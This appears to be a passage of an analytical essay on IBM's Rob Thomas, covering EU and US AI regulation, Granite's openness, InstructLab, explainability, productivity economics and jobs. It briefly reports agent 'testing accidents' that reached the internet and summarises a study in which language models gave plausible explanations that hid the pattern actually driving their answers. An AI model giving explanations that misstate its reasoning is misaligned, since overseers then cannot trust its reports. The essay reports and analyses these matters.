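The EU's AI Act regulates both uses and models. It treats credit scoring as a high-risk use, much as IBM recommends, and separately imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems, the part of the law closest to IBM's proposal, until December 2027 at the earliest.

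In IANS's *India ready to play a bigger role on global AI stage* (2026), Krishna said that overregulation in Europe had left "no ecosystem at all". This is an exaggeration, since France's Mistral became a prominent developer of open-weight models. Although Meta refused to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, IBM signed it in 2025, which suggests that IBM found the code's duties bearable.

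The testing accidents have exposed a gap in the Act. Some lawyers argue that its exemption for research covers them, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. A test that reaches the internet by mistake doesn't clearly fit either category, because its designers intended a simulation but its effects are real. The exemption seems less likely to apply to a model already on sale, such as Haiku 4.5. Reuters reported on 4 December, citing Bloomberg, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month.

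The US framework looks much lighter on paper. The Trump administration considered licensing the most powerful models before issuing the June order, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*. The order instead set up a 30-day window in which developers may voluntarily submit frontier models, as GMF's *A Tap on the Brakes?* (2026) explained.

In practice the government has gone further. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of another model at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats the result as de facto licensing. As of early November the administration was refusing to release information about the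 framework, according to The Information.

Anyone worried about regulatory capture should prefer the EU's model rules to private negotiations between officials and a few large developers. The European rules are burdensome, but companies and critics can read them and use them to challenge a decision. When officials negotiate privately, outsiders can't easily tell whether a decision reflects danger, lobbying or politics.

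### Whether small and open developers can be exempt

Krishna's best argument against licensing is that large companies can absorb the cost more easily than small ones. This depends heavily on where lawmakers draw the line. The EU presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", and so carries the heaviest duties, if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common estimate of training computation is six times the number of weights times the number of tokens, the fragments of text used in training. IBM's Granite 3.0 model with 8 billion weights trained on about 12 trillion tokens:

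6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (12 × 10¹²) ≈ 5.8 × 10²³

That is about a seventeenth of the threshold. The Act also excuses many open models below the threshold from some of the paperwork. A rule on frontier developers can therefore exempt most small companies and university projects, although regulators would have to revise the threshold as smaller models become more capable. Rules on uses can burden small organisations too. A local lender, for example, must assess and monitor its system even if it never trained a model, and IBM sells software for that work.

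Exempting smaller models does not help open frontier models. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released with open weights in 2024, took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ calculations to train, nearly four times the EU threshold. Meta could afford to test such a model, document it and report accidents before publishing the weights. But a duty to monitor every later user or withdraw copies would amount to a ban on publishing the weights, so supporters of open models have good reason to oppose such a duty even if they accept testing before release.

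## What Thomas tells companies about data, trust and jobs

Thomas speaks in public mostly as an adviser to companies. His advice has changed little since 2019. He tells them to organize their data, use models they can inspect and adapt, start with dull tasks and not be afraid of the technology.

### The AI Ladder

Thomas (2019) set out his scheme in a short report, *The AI Ladder*, which he and his IBM colleague Paul Zikopoulos expanded into a book of the same name the next year. The ladder has four rungs. A company first collects its data, so that staff can reach it wherever it is stored. It then organises the data by cleaning it, cataloguing it and controlling who may see or change it. Third, it analyses the data by building models, running them and tracking their performance. Finally, it "infuses" AI into ordinary work such as payroll and customer service. In the report, a company modernises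 its computer systems before the first rung, but in the book Thomas and Zikopoulos (2020) expect this to happen along the way.

Thomas's main example is an unnamed oil and gas company that wanted to preserve what its best engineers knew. It had 30 years of dense engineering records, and AI let employees across the company draw on them when planning complex projects. Thomas describes only the top rung in this case, but the company presumably also had to gather the records, work out which versions were current and test whether the system found the right ones. Without the second rung, an engineer might get a confident-sounding answer based on a design the company had abandoned.

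Thomas blames poor data preparation for the vast majority of AI failures. He cites no figures, but the claim was plausible in 2019, when companies often trained models on their own records. A language model comes already trained, so a company can now get some use out of one on the first day. Data preparation still matters whenever a good answer depends on the company's own documents.

In *AI Value Creators*, Thomas, Zikopoulos and Soule (2025) revised the ladder for language models. They want companies to move from "+AI", which adds AI to existing processes, to "AI+", which redesigns the processes around it. They also want companies to adapt models with their own data, rather than only rent someone else's models. PPC Land's *Building AI value creators* gives the reasons as control over data and less dependence on outside providers, which repeats Thomas's lock-in argument.

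The book also predicts that no single model will dominate, partly because more than a million language models exist. That number is weak evidence, since most of them are variants of a few originals and customers could still mostly use two or three.

Thomas's advice on where to start with AI has become more modest. In 2020 he and Zikopoulos wrote that AI might raise productivity a hundredfold or, in some cases, a thousandfold. In Six Five Media's *The View From Davos with IBM's Rob Thomas* (2026), he said AI was best used for boring tasks in departments such as human resources, procurement and finance. He recommended judging a project by whether it makes a process cheaper or faster, and warned that companies would earn no return from having AI draft emails that another AI then summarises. This is sensible, because a company already knows what its back office costs and can tell whether that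 cost has fallen.

### How open Granite is

IBM's Granite models are the best evidence that the company practises what Thomas recommends. The latest version, Granite 4.2, came out on 25 August 2026 in sizes of 3, 8 and 30 billion weights. IBM releases these language models under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that lets anyone use, change and sell them if they keep the legal notices. The licence doesn't cap users' revenue, a restriction that IBM's David Cox complained about in other companies' licences.

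*IBM releases Granite 4.2* (van Weelie, 2026) reports that the largest model scored 57% on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real bugs in open-source programs. That is respectable for a model companies can run on their own machines, but leading closed models passed that score in early 2025.

IBM publishes the weights of its Granite models, technical papers on how it trained them and some of its data sets. It signs the model files, so a customer can check that a file came from IBM and that nobody has altered it. IBM also reports that Granite was the first open family of language models to gain ISO 42001 certification, after outside auditors spent months examining how the company manages AI development. The certificate covers IBM's procedures, so it is weak evidence that any particular answer will be good.

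IBM doesn't publish the complete training data, or everything an outsider would need to rebuild the models. Some Granite models also come with stricter terms. IBM Research's *Granite 4.2 brings native reasoning to enterprise agents* announced a small speech model, trained on restricted data, for non-commercial use only.

Even so, IBM discloses far more than its competitors. Researchers at Stanford and other universities gave it 95 points out of 100 in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the highest score in the index's history. The average was about 41. The index measures how much companies disclose about their models and how they build them, so a company can earn points by describing data that it doesn't release. A bank choosing a model should still take the score seriously, because most suppliers won't even describe their data.

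Thomas's 2024 definition of "open" requires code that anyone can see, get and contribute to. Anyone can download Granite and look at its weights, though these reveal much less than source code does. Contribution is the hardest condition to meet, because outsiders have no obvious way to correct a model's weights.

### InstructLab

IBM and Red Hat launched InstructLab in May 2024 to solve this problem. Contributors would submit examples of what a model should know or do, and the project would use them to train the model. It used a method called LAB, which Sudalairaj and colleagues at IBM had described two months earlier in *LAB: Large-Scale Alignment for ChatBots*.

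Suppose an insurer wants a model to turn phone call notes into claim summaries. The method begins with a taxonomy, a branching list of knowledge and skills. An employee adds "summarise a claim call" at the end of a suitable branch, then writes about five examples, each with notes and a good summary. To teach facts rather than a skill, the employee would also supply a source document.

A second model, the teacher, uses the examples to write many more like them. It works through the taxonomy branch by branch so that the new examples cover all of it, because it would otherwise tend to repeat the topics it handles best. The teacher then evaluates its own output and discards unsuitable questions and poor answers. For factual questions, it checks the answers against the source document.

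The model trains on the surviving examples in stages. It learns knowledge first, from short answers and later from longer ones, before it learns skills. Later stages repeat some of the earlier material, which reduces the risk that the model forgets what it has learned.

The results were good for early 2024. The IBM team applied the method to Meta's Llama 2 model with 13 billion weights, using the open model Mixtral as the teacher. The new version scored 7.23 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, against 6.65 for Meta's own chat version. It also narrowly beat WizardLM, a version of the same model trained with OpenAI's much stronger GPT-4, but did worse on school mathematics problems. IBM had shown that a developer could train a competitive chat model without a closed teacher or a large staff of human writers. The main weakness is that the teacher also does the grading, so mistakes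 it can't detect end up in the training data.

InstructLab's techniques have lasted better than its plan for public contributions. In October 2025 Red Hat built on them in a broader toolkit, which companies can use privately, with separate libraries for preparing documents, generating synthetic data and training models. IBM Research's announcement of Granite 4.2 describes a trillion tokens of synthetic code and several stages of reinforcement learning, but it doesn't mention InstructLab or public contributions. IBM seems to have kept synthetic data and staged training while continuing to build Granite in-house. Granite is therefore open to use and adapt, but it doesn't meet the part of Thomas's definition that says anyone can contribute.

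### Answering "why"

Thomas described trust most specifically in a 2024 conversation with Malcolm Gladwell on Smart Talks with IBM. Gladwell asked whether Scout Advisor, a system IBM built with the Spanish football club Sevilla to find overlooked players, explained why it recommended one player over another. Thomas replied that any AI system has to provide that explanation, or it becomes a black box. He said the explanation should cover the data sources, the model, the reasoning and how well the system performs. He also wanted to know whether the system is robust, meaning that it gives the same answer twice from the same data.

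IBM sells watsonx.governance, a product for keeping such records. For each use of a model, the software keeps a factsheet with the purpose, the model's version, its standard instructions, the test results and the approvers' names. Once the system is running, the software scores samples of its output and alerts staff if quality drops. If the system answers from documents, the software can also score how closely an answer matches the passages the system found.

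These records help people catch mistakes. If Scout Advisor recommends a winger because of a report about another player with the same surname, a scout who can see the source will quickly catch the error. Records of model versions matter too. Thomas told Gladwell about a bank that got poor results from a Granite model in February because it was still using the previous October's version, which he called "effectively useless". The bank's results improved greatly with the January version, but any tests it had run on the old model no longer applied.

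But a list of sources doesn't fully explain a recommendation. Suppose the system found three accurate reports on the winger. The record shows that the model received them, but not whether it relied on the player's speed, a scout's enthusiastic adjectives or the name of a famous former club. The club could learn more by removing one report at a time and seeing whether the recommendation changes. Even that would show only what influenced this recommendation, and the influences might differ for the next player.

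Asking a model for its reasoning doesn't reliably show how it reached its answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice examples in which the right answer was always A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, including when it was wrong, and wrote plausible explanations that almost never mentioned the pattern.

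Thomas's test of robustness is also too easy, because a system can pass it by giving the same wrong answer every time. Engineers usually call a system robust if its answers stay sound when the input changes slightly, for example when a scout rewords a report.

Thomas formed his view of how companies should explain AI decisions when they used simpler models. In 2019 he wrote that a bank should be able to tell customers why it had refused them a loan and how they could change the decision. With a small statistical model, the bank can calculate how much each factor affected the decision. Nobody can yet do this reliably for a large language model, so the bank would do better to let a simpler model make the decision and use the language model to explain it in plain English.

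In Davos, Thomas took a more relaxed view of errors. He said people get plenty wrong too, so a mistake by AI is no excuse for refusing to use it. He is right that companies should compare error rates. But detecting errors early matters more with AI, because a fault in a shared lending model can affect every applicant, not just those at one careless loan officer's branch.

### The productivity paradox

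Thomas's main answer to people who fear AI is an argument about economic growth, which he calls the productivity paradox. He starts from what he describes as an old investing formula:

GDP growth = productivity growth + population growth + debt growth

Populations in most rich countries will soon stop growing, and higher interest rates limit borrowing. That leaves productivity as the source of economic growth, and Thomas thinks AI is the best way to raise it. Paradoxically, people fear AI will ruin them when, as he told Gladwell, it is "the only thing that can save us". He repeated the argument in early 2026, and growth is also the first of the "equations for AI persuasion" in *AI Value Creators*.

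The formula is wrong as it stands. If a country's workforce grows by 0.2% a year, its output per worker by 1.5% and its debt by 5%, Thomas's formula gives growth of 6.7%. But total output is the number of workers multiplied by output per worker, so it grows by about 1.7%.

Economists usually divide growth among labour, capital and a remainder called total factor productivity, which covers better technology and better ways of working. Capital earns about a third of national income in many countries, so a standard version is:

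output growth = total factor productivity growth + ⅓ × capital growth + ⅔ × labour growth

If capital grows by 2.3% and total factor productivity by 0.8%, the same country's growth is:

0.8 + (⅓ × 2.3) + (⅔ × 0.2) ≈ 1.7%

Debt matters only through what it pays for and is not a separate term. If companies borrow to build factories and capital growth rises to 3.2%, output growth rises to 2.0%. If a government borrows to pay for tax cuts, people may spend more for a while, but the country's capacity to produce stays about the same.

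Gulf Today's *AI may be the US economy's only hope* (2026) makes a similar argument but treats debt as a burden. It estimates that productivity must raise US output by at least 2.5% a year for the country to cope with heavy debt and a falling population. This makes more sense than Thomas's version, because large government debts are easier to carry when the economy grows.

Thomas's main argument still holds after the correction. Once a country's workforce stops growing, its output can grow only if each worker produces more. AI is one way to do that, along with machinery, education and other technology. Thomas himself gave a reason to doubt that AI is the only way. He said in Davos that the operating margins of large US companies had risen from 13% in 2019 to 19%, and that he wasn't sure AI had caused any of the increase. Margins are a poor measure of productivity, since they also rise when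 companies charge more. But if Thomas is right that technology raised them, companies became much more efficient before AI contributed much.

Economists disagree widely about how much AI will add. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* contrasts Daron Acemoglu, who projected a productivity gain of 0.71% over ten years, with Anton Korinek, whose scenarios reach 18% growth a year. AI Frontiers calls this a 25-fold difference, but that figure compares a ten-year gain with a one-year gain. The annual gap is about 250-fold. Acemoglu made his estimate in 2024 and assumed that AI would take over just under 5% of tasks within a decade. That now looks too low, though that doesn't make Korinek's fastest scenario likely.

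On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Korinek explained that if AI replaces more and more labour, a larger share of income goes to the owners of capital, which includes AI systems. National output could then rise while many people's wages fall.

A need for growth doesn't make AI safe, either. If economies need growth, going without AI would be costly, which is a good reason to want its benefits. But someone worried about cyberattacks or loss of control can accept all of Thomas's economics and stay just as worried. The need for growth is also disputed. In *AI Value Creators*, Thomas and colleagues try to show that readers have no choice by quoting the anthropologist Jason Hickel's remark that governments' pursuit of growth "is no longer a matter of choice". Yet Hickel is a leading critic of that pursuit and argues that rich countries should give it up.

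### IBM's savings

Thomas cites IBM as proof that AI saves money. IBM told investors that its productivity programme was saving $3.5 billion a year by the end of 2024 and $4.5 billion by the end of 2025. Quartr's *IBM (IBM) Fireside chat summary* (2026) gives $5.5 billion for May 2026. In October Thomas said that IBM had cut $6 billion from its back office, "all through using AI to automate repetitive tasks", according to the AI-assisted quotations in *Robert Thomas*.

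That last claim is hard to accept. Thomas said that four years earlier IBM had spent 12% of its revenue on general and administrative costs. IBM's revenue in 2022 was about $60 billion, so those costs were roughly $7 billion, and cutting $6 billion would have left only about $1 billion. The savings must include other kinds of spending. IBM has credited them to simpler computer systems and reorganised teams as well as AI. The programme has probably saved IBM a great deal, but nobody outside the company can tell how much of that came from AI.

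Thomas's figure for programming went out of date quickly. In January 2025 he put AI's share of code-writing at 6%. Google had said three months earlier that AI generated more than a quarter of its new code, and by late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies. Companies count this differently, since some include every suggestion a programmer accepts, but different counting methods can't explain such a large change. A company that planned its programmer hiring around Thomas's figure would have been badly wrong within two years.

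### Jobs

Thomas ended his 2019 report by denying that AI would replace managers. Instead, he wrote, "the managers who use AI will replace the managers who do not." That leaves open how many managers companies will need. If AI lets one manager do the work of two, a company may need half as many.

He has been blunter elsewhere. The 2020 book compares the companies that AI will disrupt to the makers of buggy whips and photographic film. In 2024 he told Gladwell that IBM's software could take over nearly any repetitive task from people, citing a shipping company whose port paperwork now took minutes instead of hours. *AI Value Creators* is more hopeful, and one section calls widely available technology a "job creator".

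IBM's own record on jobs is mixed. Krishna said in 2023 that AI could replace about 30% of some 26,000 back-office jobs within five years, or roughly 7,800. Two years later he said that AI had taken over the work of a few hundred human resources staff, while IBM's total employment had grown because it hired more programmers and salespeople. Fore (2025) reported in November that IBM was laying off thousands of people while Krishna promised to hire more graduates. Workers who lose back-office jobs are rarely the ones hired for new jobs in areas such as software sales.

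Independent studies found little overall job loss up to 2025, though young workers fared worse. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records and found no significant effect on earnings or hours in occupations where chatbots had spread widely. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used US payroll records and found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13% in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to the least exposed. Employment of older workers in the same occupations had not fallen similarly.

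Both findings may be right, because an employer that needs fewer beginners can stop hiring them without dismissing anyone, which would barely affect the average worker at first. The studies mostly cover chatbots rather than the agents that companies began to use widely in 2026. They partly support Thomas against predictions of immediate mass unemployment, but they are weak evidence that new graduates needn't worry.

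### Fear and business

At an investors' conference in October 2026, Thomas said that fear was the main obstacle to companies' use of AI. He criticised software companies for presenting their own products as dangerous, and said that scaring customers would not "be good for business for anybody".

He is probably right that such warnings hurt sales, but they could still be true. IBM itself used the danger of AI-assisted attacks to promote its Lightwell patching service.

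Companies also hesitate for reasons other than fear. In a survey IBM (2026) published in June, two-thirds of technology chiefs said they were accountable for AI systems they did not fully control. IBM sells software to fix that problem, so it has an interest in the result. But if the figure is roughly right, many of these executives have good reason to be cautious, and better control over their systems would help them more than optimism would.
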